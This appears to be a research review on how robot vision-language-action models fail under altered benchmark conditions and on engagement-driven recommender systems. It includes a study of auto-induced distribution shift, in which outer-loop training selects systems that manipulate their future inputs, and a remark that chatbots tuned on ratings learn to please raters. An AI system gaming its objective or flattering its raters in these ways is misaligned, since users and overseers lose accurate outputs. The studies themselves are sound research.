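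| Model | Standard LIBERO | All altered tasks | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 15.6 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 23.0 | 8.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 53.6 | 13.8 | 6.0 | 58.8 | 85.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.6 | 56.4 | 31.9 | 79.5 | 88.7 |
| ABot-M0 | 96.8 | 80.0 | 65.7 | 60.8 | 83.9 | 94.9 |
| SimpleMemVLA | 97.5 | 78.4 | 76.9 | 68.4 | 68.6 | 96.4 |

OpenVLA-OFT, the best of the ten models that Fei and colleagues tested, lost 27.5 points between the standard and altered tasks. The newer models ABot-M0 and SimpleMemVLA lost about 17 and 19 points. Their losses are roughly a third smaller, mostly because they perform better with moved cameras and unfamiliar starting poses.

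A second camera on the robot's wrist explains some of the good scores. OpenVLA-OFT's wrist camera keeps a close view of the object when the main camera moves, and a version of the model without it scored only 10.4% on the camera changes. The wrist camera also helps in poor light. When Fei and colleagues blacked out only the main camera, three models still succeeded between 43% and 67% of the time, but with both cameras blacked out, success was close to zero.

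The scores for reworded instructions are harder to interpret. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction, its success rate hardly changed on the object suite and fell substantially only on the suite of long tasks. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup it had been trained to fetch. Success dropped almost to zero, and the robot still tended to go for the original object. This is closer to goal misgeneralisation than grasping at the air is, because the robot can still carry out a task, but not the one in the instruction.

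A model can therefore do well on reworded instructions by ignoring the words. SimpleMemVLA's lower score in this category may mean that it uses them more. It writes a sentence describing the current step, and its internal representation of that sentence guides the movement, so misreading an instruction could hurt its performance more. This explanation is a guess, and changing which objects the instructions name would test it better.

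Most of these tests change one thing at a time, but a robot in a new building may face several changes at once. Suppose a policy keeps 80% of its usual successes when the camera moves, and 80% when the lighting changes. If the two effects multiplied, it would keep 64% when both change. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT and found that success was consistently lower than multiplying the separate effects would predict. Separate tests can therefore overstate how well a policy performs when conditions change together.

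### Broader competence or adaptation to the test

The improvement on LIBERO-Plus could mean that models have become more generally competent, or only that they handle this test's changes better. Fei and colleagues' training experiment shows how easily the second can happen. They further trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful demonstrations they had generated under altered conditions. Its overall score on the altered tasks rose from 67.9% to 79.5%, about the same as the 2026 models' scores.

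But the gain was very uneven. Success with moved cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, while success from unfamiliar starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. If the model had learned spatial relationships in general, its success from unfamiliar starting poses would probably have risen more. It seems mainly to have learned to handle new viewpoints, from data produced by the same system that generated the test.

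This explanation fits ABot-M0 and SimpleMemVLA less well, because they trained without the altered tasks and still improved a great deal on starting poses. Their gains are better evidence of real robustness. However, the test is public, and developers can choose the design that scores best on it, so selection may account for part of a model's score even if the model never trained on the altered tasks.

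In June 2026, Xu and colleagues reported LIBERO-PRO scores for moved objects and for instructions that named a different object in the same scene. Averaged over both changes and all four suites, π0.5 succeeded 11% of the time and their own model 27%. When the instruction named a different object, π0.5 scored at most 1% on every suite. So a model can become much less sensitive to cameras and lighting while the field still has trouble getting robots to follow new instructions.

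Xu and colleagues raised the score by changing the order of training. They first trained the movement-producing part of the policy on pictures and movements, without instructions, and then introduced language. The idea is that this part can already produce movements when instructions are added, so it is less likely to rely on visual shortcuts.

They also compared their model with π0.5 on a real robot, after training both on 30 demonstrations of each task. With familiar objects, π0.5 succeeded in 27 of 30 trials and their model in 29. With unfamiliar objects, containers and surroundings, π0.5 succeeded in 16 of 40 trials and their model in 28.

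A further experiment produced a failure similar to the one with the bowl and the stove. Both models did well at storing items in a box and putting objects on a plate when the instructions came one at a time. When a single prompt described both jobs, Xu and colleagues' model still did well, but π0.5 almost always failed. It typically tried to put everything in the box and never moved on to the second job. π0.5 had the separate skills but lacked the ability to work through a longer instruction.

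### Physical robots in unfamiliar places

Simulated tests can vary only what their designers thought of. RoboArena, a 2025 project at seven academic institutions, instead let evaluators choose their own tasks and surroundings. In each comparison, two anonymous policies attempted the same task in the same scene, one after the other. The ranking from 612 comparisons was closer to an exhaustive reference ranking than the one from conventional testing at a single site. However, RoboArena used only one type of robot arm.

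*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) extended this method to several types of robot. The study ran 5,699 comparisons of eight systems at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. Five of the systems were vision-language-action models, and three were general-purpose AI models that controlled the robots through a software interface. None had been trained for the specific tasks.

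Nguyen and colleagues grouped the tasks into six categories, such as picking and placing, opening and closing, and using tools. No system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any category. On tasks that evaluators rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, 30.7% of attempts succeeded. On tasks rated 9 or 10, only 0.4% succeeded, and the robots typically met almost none of the intermediate requirements.

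In 901 direct comparisons, the general-purpose model got further with the task 394 times, the specialised model 265 times, and the rest were ties. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra made 12.1 and 11.0 percentage points more progress on the task than the specialised models, while Grok 4.7 made 7.5 points less. Broad ability may therefore help in unfamiliar places, but it did not make these systems reliable.

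In a second part of the study, the five specialised models received 100 demonstrations of each of 20 tasks. The best model on each of three robots then did far better, averaging 82.4% on a cheap single arm, 84.0% on a research arm and 93.6% on a two-armed robot. No model completed any task on a humanoid robot.

Like the scores on standard LIBERO, these high scores came from tests that resembled the training demonstrations. Nguyen and colleagues recorded the demonstrations at the test site, on the same robot, and tested it on the demonstrated tasks, though object positions and conditions could vary. The contrast with the 13% ceiling doesn't show precisely how much unfamiliar places lower success rates, because the two parts of the study used different tasks. But a buyer who saw only the high scores would probably expect far too much of a robot in a new building.

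The models also ranked differently with and without task training. On the research arm, π0.5 came last of the five specialised models without it and first with it. The rank correlation between the two conditions was −0.40 on that arm, −0.20 on the cheap arm and 0.20 on the two-armed robot. These correlations are imprecise because there were only five models, and each condition used different starting versions of them. Still, they give no reason to assume that the model that learns a demonstrated task best will also perform best without demonstrations.

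Where systems are tested can affect how they rank. Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split the sites into two random halves and ranked the systems separately in each. On the research arm and the two-armed robot, about 85% of pairs of systems were in the same order in both halves. On the cheap arm, only 59% were, not much above the 50% expected by chance.

### How well simulated rankings predict real ones

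Physical trials are slow and expensive, so it would be useful if simulators could stand in for them. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 120 simulated household tasks. The models had learned their movements from recordings of real robots, so they could not have learned to exploit a simulator's errors. The best model, π0.5, succeeded 28.0% of the time, and only 15.3% when the instructions were vague.

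Four of the models also had RoboArena scores, and they ranked in the same order on both tests. This is encouraging, but four models have only 24 possible orders, so the rankings would match by chance about 4% of the time. The scores themselves had a lower correlation of 0.68. A simulator could rank these models correctly and still predict their success rates poorly.

On two easy tasks, Yang and colleagues also varied the conditions one at a time. π0.5 succeeded in 95% of trials when objects started within 20 centimetres of their usual positions, and in 62.5% when they started within 30 centimetres. Changes in lighting did little harm, but moving the wrist camera cut success to 60%. π0.5 had learned from a large and varied collection of real recordings, and its tolerance of moved objects suggests that the memorised motions in LIBERO-PRO owe much to narrow training data rather than to a fixed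 limit of this type of model.

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison, with 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones. Each model's developers could use 100 demonstrations per task for most of the simulated tasks and all of the real ones. The highest success rate by any model was 8.8% in simulation and 12.8% on real robots. Experienced people operating the same kinds of robot remotely succeeded 76% of the time in simulation and every time in reality, so the hardware was capable of the real tasks.

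One group of simulated tasks, which bears directly on general competence, required the models to use skills they had seen in training for new goals. No model succeeded more than 1.7% of the time, while the human operators succeeded about 80% of the time. In another group, Chen and colleagues compared the models' scores in ordinary scenes with their scores in scenes that had random clutter, lighting and backgrounds. The model that scored best in ordinary scenes scored 93% lower in the random ones, where two models that had scored nearly as well in ordinary scenes did much better.

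Success rates from different tests are hard to compare, even for the same model, because the tasks differ. After 100 demonstrations per task, π0.5 succeeded 12.8% of the time on RoboDojo's real tasks and 93.6% of the time on RoboColosseum's two-armed robot. RoboDojo's tasks included plugging in a charger and taking apart LEGO, while some of RoboColosseum's involved drawers and a microwave door.

Ten models have scores on both the simulated and the real RoboDojo tests. The rank correlation between their average scores on the two tests, which give credit for partial progress, is about 0.58. Most of that agreement comes from the top and bottom of the rankings, where π0.5 came first in both tests and the same two models came last. Among the seven in between, the correlation is about −0.2, so the simulated scores did not help in choosing among them.

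Two limitations weaken this result as evidence against simulators. Chen and colleagues didn't design the simulated and real tasks as matching pairs, so a model's rank could change because the tasks required different skills. They also ran only 10 real trials per task, with one training run for each type of robot, so some of the reordering may be chance. For example, the model X-VLA scored about four times as high as the model InternVLA-A1 in simulation, but on the real robots X-VLA completed 6 of 180 trials and InternVLA-A1 completed 13.

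## Recommender systems: engagement compared with what users say they want

Anyone watching a robot trial can see whether the charger ended up in the socket, but a company that runs a video feed can't see whether a video was worth watching. It can record only what users do, such as clicking, watching, replying or lingering. This behaviour is called *engagement*, and most large feeds use it as a proxy for what users want. Economists call a want inferred from behaviour a *revealed preference*. A *stated preference* is what people say they want when asked.

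### How an engagement-based feed ranks posts

The social network X, formerly Twitter, released the code for its current feed on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. As X describes it, the system gathers posts from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the network. A model predicts the probability that the user will engage with each post in various ways, and a weighted combination of these predictions gives the post's score:

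score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + …

Social media recommender systems score posts and place those with higher scores higher in the feed. Twitter's system from April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and spending at least two minutes on a post, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*.

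Suppose a feed has to rank two posts for one user. The first explains a change to her local bus routes, and the second insults people who vote as she does. The weights below are invented.

| Predicted action | Weight | Bus post | Insulting post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| Reply | 10 | 1% | 8% |
| Linger for two minutes | 8 | 5% | 10% |
| Press "not interested" | −50 | 0.1% | 1% |
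| **Score** | | **0.65** | **1.15** |

The insulting post ranks first because she is likely to argue with it. If asked, she would say she wanted fewer posts like it and more like the other one. The fault is in the specification, which counts an angry reply as a sign that she wants the post. A more accurate model would not help, because every prediction in the table could already be exactly right.

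The button gives her some influence. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, a commentary on the 2023 code, describes the high weight on predicted negative feedback as good news, because users can improve their feeds by marking what they don't want. In the example, though, the insulting post stays on top until the predicted chance of her pressing the button reaches 2%. Platforms also change their weights often, so a published formula soon goes out of date.

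### When longer sessions mean less value

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models people whose impulses conflict with their considered preferences. It gives the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that somebody will take it away. The model assumes a platform that aims only to make its users happy, so any harm comes from misreading what they want.

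In a model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a user looks at one item after another. Her reflective side gets an average value *v* from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it wants to continue with probability *q*. For each item, she also gives up *W*, the value of whatever else she could be doing. Her impulsive side ignores all of this, and with probability *p*, which they call the content's "moreishness", it takes her straight on to the next item even if her reflective side would rather stop.

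A visit therefore has two parts. On average she sees 1/(1 − *q*) items while she still wants to be there, and then another *p*/(1 − *p*) because she can't stop. This gives

items per visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

value per visit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

If the value would be negative, her reflective side keeps her away altogether. The table works through some cases with *W* = 1.

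| Content | *v* | *q* | *p* | Items per visit | Value per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Better and longer-lasting interest | 1.55 | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 11 |
| More moreish | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| Still more moreish | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| Slightly moreish and better | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 6 |
| Very moreish and better | 1.82 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 4.2 |

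Content that holds her considered interest for longer raises both session length and value. Increasing moreishness alone lengthens sessions but lowers their value, until she suddenly quits when *p* passes about 0.83 in this example. Just before that point, her sessions are at their longest, at 15 items, and she gets no value from them. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness changes, the setting that maximises session length leaves the user with zero value.

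In the last two rows, content becomes more enjoyable as it becomes more moreish. Session length and value rise together at first, but then value falls while sessions keep getting longer. A platform that looked only at session length couldn't tell whether value was rising or falling, and it couldn't distinguish the two kinds of content that both produce 14-item visits. It could also miss improvements, because if *v* alone rises, a user who already visits gets more value but her sessions stay the same length.

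The model depends on a judgement that the reflective side's preferences are the real ones. It also assumes that the user can correctly estimate what an average visit is worth to her. A user who underestimates how long she will watch might keep returning to a feed that leaves her worse off, and the platform would never get the warning that her sudden departure would have given.

Users can try to train a feed by refusing tempting content. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, analyses this strategy for an algorithm that maximises time spent. If tempting videos keep a user watching for ten minutes and the ones she values more keep her watching for four, recommending the valued ones yields more watch time only if she opens fewer than 40% of the tempting ones. With each refusal she gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later, so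 only users who plan far enough ahead succeed. Shirali finds that a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, can greatly reduce the foresight they need.

### An audit of Twitter

Milli and colleagues tested whether a real engagement-based feed differed from what its users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about each tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

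Comparing with the chronological feed matters because people choose whom to follow, so an angry feed could reflect a user's choice to follow angry accounts. The table gives the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
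| Partisanship | | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political out-group | | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the out-group | | −0.17 |
| Reader's stated preference for such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The algorithm also selected tweets that expressed more sadness and anxiety. Readers felt happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected them to feel happier and less angry, sad or anxious, reasoning that a platform wants people to come back. Ratings of the tweets by the language model GPT-4 were broadly similar to the participants' ratings, so the findings about the tweets' content don't depend only on how participants read them.

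Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, but they liked its political tweets less than the chronological ones. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithmic feed made people spend more time on the platform, so for political content, the feed that increased time spent was not the one participants said they preferred. The overall result, a tiny preference for the algorithm's tweets, gives much less support to the idea that the feed worked against its users.

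Milli and colleagues then built an alternative feed for each person. They scored each of the roughly twenty tweets 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and kept the top ten. The alternative feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's, and its political tweets were less partisan and less hostile.

The feed based on users' stated preferences reduced partisanship mostly by removing tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between this feed and Twitter's. A feed that gives people what they ask for might therefore show them fewer opposing views without making them friendlier to people who hold those views. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided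 much of this problem, which suggests that designers may need a social aim as well as users' preferences.

The alternative feed drew from a very small pool of tweets, about half of which Twitter's algorithm had already picked. Polite tweets from the other political side may have been too rare in that pool for anyone to ask for more of them. Participants may also have tired of answering questions about twenty tweets. They were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

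The audit also captured only one moment, so it could not measure how a feed changes its users or their posts over time. In an experiment on Facebook and Instagram, Guess and colleagues found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on political polarisation after up to three months. The immediate changes in feeling that Milli and colleagues measured may not last.

### Applications and jobs

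Job recommendation offers another way to compare behaviour with value, because applying for a job and getting it are separate events. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, ran two field experiments with the French public employment service. In their model, the value of showing somebody a vacancy is proportional to

*p* × [−log(1 − *a*)],

where *a* is the probability that the person applies and *p* is the probability that an application succeeds. The logarithm reflects the fact that people are more likely to apply for jobs that would benefit them more. Suppose one vacancy has a 10% chance of attracting an application and a 2% chance of success, while another has chances of 6% and 10%. A system that ranks by predicted applications puts the first on top, although the second is worth about three times as much.

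In the larger experiment, in June 2023, 30,973 job seekers each received ten recommendations from one of six systems, assigned at random. The system trained to predict applications produced the most clicks and applications, but only 2.2% of those applications led to a hire. The figure was 4.0% for a system that combined predicted hires with people's stated search criteria, and 3.9% for one trained only on hires. The gap in total hires was smaller because the application-trained system generated more applications. That system produced about 1.1 hires per 10,000 recommendations, compared with 1.5 and 1.4 for the other two.

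With so few hires, these differences could easily be due to chance. A fourth system had a raw success rate of only 1.0%, but it scored highest when Bied and colleagues used their model to estimate value, with the system trained on applications a close second. They describe the gap between ranking by applications and ranking by value as "quantitatively modest". People applied for so few of the vacancies that even a good estimate of value didn't change the ranking much. Bied and colleagues expect a larger gap where recommendations have more influence on whether people apply.

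The experiment also gave a reason for caution about replacing behaviour with stated preferences. One of the six systems matched vacancies to what job seekers had told the employment service they wanted, such as occupation, wage and commuting distance. Participants gave its suggestions an average rating of 4.9 out of 10, the lowest of any system. The system trained on applications scored highest, at about 5.7. Past behaviour was a better guide to how people would rate a particular job than their own general description of the job they wanted. However, the employment service had set the weight of each criterion, so the low rating may partly reflect how the system combined the answers.

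### Evidence that personalisation helps

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) estimates how much Netflix's recommendations add to viewing. The study fits a model of choice to data on two million users in the United States and about 7,000 films and series, then calculates how viewing would change under simpler systems. Engagement would fall by 4% with the type of algorithm Netflix used a decade earlier, by 12% if Netflix recommended the most popular titles to everyone, and by 16% with random suggestions. The older algorithm and the popularity ranking would also make viewing less diverse.

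A feed could raise viewing simply by showing people titles. To separate this effect from that of matching titles to users' tastes, Zielnicki and colleagues compared users who received a recommendation for a title with average users who didn't. Existing taste explained 51% of the difference in viewing, and the effect of showing the title to anybody explained only 7%. The remaining 42% came from showing it to people who were more influenced by a recommendation. Their model also predicted fairly well how viewing shifted between titles in a randomised experiment (correlation 0.86).

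This is good evidence that the system finds things people will choose to watch. It doesn't show whether they are glad afterwards, and Zielnicki and colleagues, most of whom worked for Netflix, decline to make precise claims about value to users. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a 12% fall in viewing could mean that users lost programmes they valued or escaped some that they couldn't stop watching. However, Netflix subscribers pay every month and can leave, which makes it harder for the company to keep recommending programmes they regret watching.

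Shopping gives better evidence of what people value than engagement does, because shoppers pay for what they choose. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised rankings brought shoppers substantial gains over a standard bestseller list, though some gained much more than others. This measure still infers value from choices, so it would count an impulse purchase as a benefit.

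### Why surveys can mislead too

What users say they want depends on how they are asked. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants compared an ordinary feed with one built from their stated wishes. When an interview drew out those wishes, 48% preferred the new feed and 29% the ordinary one. When participants specified their wishes by hand in a structured form, the split was 33% to 28%, which was not significant. If a feed built from such a form fails, that does not show that people are wrong about what they want, since the form may have captured their wishes poorly.

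The way researchers define a gap between words and behaviour can also create one. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) showed young adults a mock feed of eight posts and asked them to divide a budget of coins among types of content. It counted a gap when a participant engaged with low-quality news after giving that category one coin or none, which is at most 10% of their ideal feed. But someone who wants a tenth of their feed to be gossip is not being very inconsistent if they click on one gossip post out of eight.

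Surveys are also limited because few users answer them, and those who do may differ from the rest. A platform has to predict everyone else's answers, and those predictions are another proxy for what users want.

### What platforms use besides engagement

Large platforms already use both engagement and what users say they want. Meta's *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) described ranking content by predictions of behaviour and predictions based on surveys. According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), Facebook asks randomly chosen users to rate from 1 to 5 how well the video they have just seen matches their interests. It gives more weight to answers from under-represented groups and trains a model to predict the rating any user would give any video.

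According to the surveys, only 48.3% of the videos that Facebook's earlier rules had identified as matching a user's interests did. The new model raised this to 63.2%. In a test on more than ten million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports a similar result from a seven-day test on a short-video platform, where both satisfaction and watch time increased.

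These improvements raise both session length and value. They are poor evidence of how often the two conflict, because a company has good reason to launch and publicise a change that improves both. Meta still counts engagement and retention among its measures of success, and neither report describes what happened to a change that made users happier but reduced watch time.

What Instagram users view does not always match what they say interests them. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system that shows people a list of interests inferred from their activity and lets them add or remove entries. Users judged about 88.5% of the entries accurate. Of the entries they rejected, 41% came from content they had viewed but were not interested in.

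When users added interests, the system showed them a matching video the same day for an average of 79.6% of those interests. They liked 11.55% of the videos that matched an interest they had declared, compared with 9.90% of other recommendations, but spent 10% less time on each and skipped slightly more of them. A feed ranked by likes would therefore show more of these videos than one ranked by watch time. Guo and colleagues did not randomise this comparison, so users may have spent less time on the matching videos because they were shorter or less well made.

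Ranking by predicted survey answers could fail in the same way as ranking by watch time if a platform optimised for it strongly enough, just as a chatbot tuned on user ratings can learn to please its raters. Facebook's survey model uses the main system's engagement predictions as inputs, so some errors in those predictions may carry over. For now, Meta gives videos with a high predicted answer only a "modest boost", which limits how much the feed can favour videos that the model wrongly predicts people will value.

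## Recommender systems that change the data they learn from

A video feed learns from people who already use it, whether it ranks videos by predicted watch time or by predicted survey answers. The videos it shows affect what people do, and their behavior becomes the training data for its next version. People can't react to videos they never see, so the data contains little about videos the feed rarely shows. The videos it shows may also change people's interests or make them stop using the feed.

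This loop makes ordinary tests hard to interpret. Developers often test a new ranking model on *logged data*, the records of what users did under the old one. Suppose a news site has 600 moderate readers, whose clicks the model predicts correctly half the time, and 400 partisan readers, whose clicks it predicts correctly 90% of the time. Its accuracy on last month's log is 66%. The site then adopts the model, which puts inflammatory stories at the top, and 400 of the moderates leave. Accuracy rises to 77%, although the model predicts neither group better than before. The 66% was correct for the readership in the log, but using the model changed that readership.

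The same thing can happen in medicine. Krueger and colleagues cite hospital records in which pneumonia patients with asthma appeared to be at lower risk than others, because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used those records to predict low risk and given these patients less care, the prediction would have become false.

The news site's model caused a shift in the site's readership, and its accuracy rose as a result. This does not show that training taught the model to seek the shift. To teach that, training would have to favour models that drive moderates away because doing so makes the remaining readers easier to predict. If training only corrects each prediction against the click that followed, the model may drive people away by accident and never learn that this raises its score.

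### A prediction task with a loophole

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, who introduced the term auto-induced distribution shift, built a simple test of whether a training method leads a system to seek such shifts. At each step, a program predicts two random numbers, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. But if the program guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step, and therefore easy to predict.

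If each number normally has a variance of 1 and the loss is the sum of the two squared errors, a program that always guesses zero has an average loss of 2 per step. A program that distorts its second guess to just over 0.5 lowers the total to about 1.25, because it loses nothing on the first number and about 1 + 0.5² on the second.

Ordinary training almost never produced this trick. It adjusts each guess to reduce the error at the current step, where 0.5 is a worse guess than zero. The benefit of guessing 0.5 comes one step later, and the training method doesn't count it when adjusting the earlier guess.

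Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many copies of the program side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and slightly alters the new copies' settings, such as how fast they learn. It ranks the programs by the same loss as before. If one copy happens to guess above 0.5, its loss falls and the outer loop duplicates it. With large populations, the programs often ended up using the trick.

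This can also happen without an outer loop. In a second test, an agent could cooperate or defect at each step. Cooperating lost it half a point immediately and earned it a full point at the next step. The researchers trained it to maximize only the immediate reward, so it should have defected. But even without an outer loop, Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, produced agents that cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. These agents usually repeated their previous action, so when they cooperated, they tended to receive the point earned by cooperating a step earlier, and Q-learning credited that point to the current action.

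The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves the programs between several copies of the environment. A program that guesses above 0.5 has moved to another copy by the time the easy step arrives, so its own score suffers and a competitor gets the benefit. This removes the advantage such programs had in the outer loop. Context swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, although agents in small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

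### A simulated news site

The same researchers also simulated a news recommender. At each step, a reader arrives, the system chooses a type of article for the top position, and the reader clicks on something. Readers of that type visit more often if they like the top article and less often if they don't. Seeing the article also increases their interest in its topic.

The researchers wrote these effects into the simulation, so it provides no evidence that real news sites change their readers. They used it to test whether the training method makes the changes larger. Over 20 runs, recommenders trained with the outer loop became accurate sooner and changed readers' interests faster and further. The mix of readers also changed faster, and after a few hundred steps usually only one type was left.

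The researchers compared recommenders at equal accuracy, because a more accurate recommender might change its readers more just by being better at finding what they like. Recommenders trained with the outer loop changed their readers more than the others did when accuracy was above 60%, but less when accuracy was low. This suggests that the outer loop was selecting for the changes themselves, at least among the more accurate recommenders.

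Context swapping did not work well here, possibly because the effects last much longer, though this is a guess. In the prediction task, the benefit is gone after one step, so a competitor collects all of it. On the simulated site, changes in loyalty and interest build up over hundreds of steps. If 20 recommenders take turns, each returns to the same readers every 20 steps and benefits from changes it helped to make. If they all push readers in the same direction, each also benefits from the others' changes.

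*The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) shows mathematically that people who know a feed is influencing them can limit the change in their opinions by consuming less of it, while still getting some value from it. The results come from a model and numerical experiments, so researchers need field experiments to find out what happens on real platforms.

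### A sleep reminder that kept people up

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. The platform had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. For a week in spring 2022, it raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of users. The boost stopped once a user received one reminder, so it affected at most one of the roughly 400 videos a typical user receives in a day.

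Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the boosted group with 100,000 others. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the boosted group, and total use was 2.18% higher. Total use remained about 1% higher for six weeks after the campaign, then the difference disappeared. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

Random assignment makes it likely that the campaign caused the increase. People who never opened the app late at night showed no effect, as one would expect if the boost worked as designed. However, only 18.5% of the boosted group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others. If the whole effect came from the additional people who received one, their late-night use rose by about 93%. That is a startling result for a single clip of less than 30 seconds, and a replication would be useful.

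Luo and colleagues propose an explanation they call "forced exploration". If the recommender underestimates how much someone likes celebrity content, it rarely shows them any, and so it gets little evidence that it is wrong. On their account, viewers' responses to the reminder supplied that evidence. The recommender then updated its estimate of their tastes and showed them videos they found harder to stop watching.

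The main evidence is that the feeds changed and stayed changed after the boost ended. Games rose from 3.92% of recommended videos to about 4.07%, while books fell from 1.26% to about 1.23%. Among 38 categories, those that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the campaign tended to gain the most. These changes are small, and celebrity entertainment itself gained less than games or anime, which is odd if the recommender had mainly learned that users liked celebrities.

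Luo and colleagues consider several other explanations. If the reminders had simply been novel or persuasive, the effect should have faded soon after they stopped, without changing the mix of videos. If they had worked as advertisements for celebrities, users should have become more likely to watch celebrity-related videos in particular when the feed offered them, but the increase covered almost every category and had no clear link to celebrities. If the campaign had made people fonder of the platform as a whole, they would probably have watched more live streams too, but they didn't.

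Luo and colleagues also expected the largest changes among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the recommender's predictions would be least certain for them. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

Habit is harder to rule out. Luo and colleagues argue that a habit would make people repeat their old viewing patterns, whereas the mix of videos changed. But the platform also uses the time of day to rank videos. People who got used to staying up later would see more of what it normally recommends at 3 a.m., even if it had learned nothing new about their tastes. Comparing the videos the two groups received at the same hour would help separate these explanations. Luo and colleagues inferred the recommender's update from people's feeds rather than observing it directly.

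The experiment is good evidence that a small change to a feed can cause a lasting change in behaviour. The platform benefited commercially, because its income depends on how much people use the app. But the recommender was not optimising for this change. Staff designed the campaign, and its stated aim was to get people to sleep. The experiment measured how long users watched but not how they felt about it, so it can't show whether they were better off.

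### Switching X's algorithm on and off

A feed can also change its future data by influencing whom people follow. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran an experiment on this, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one that showed posts from accounts they followed. The researchers randomly assigned active US users to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final sample was 4,965 people.

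Some participants had to change feeds, and others kept the one they already used. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between those who changed and those who started on the same feed and kept it.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
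| Had no positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Only the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant. A small sample can't explain the lack of effect from switching it off, because about three times as many participants had started on the algorithmic feed. Neither change affected which party people supported or how hostile they felt towards the other side.

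Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed more conservative posts and more posts from political activists than the chronological feed did, and far fewer from news organisations. Some people who switched it on began to follow conservative activists. If they later switched it off, they would still see those activists' posts because they now followed the accounts.

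The best evidence for this comes from what participants would have seen in the chronological feed at the end of the experiment, whichever feed they had been using. The share of posts from conservative accounts in that feed was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched the algorithm on than for those who had never switched. The algorithm doesn't rank the chronological feed, so the difference most likely came from whom participants followed.

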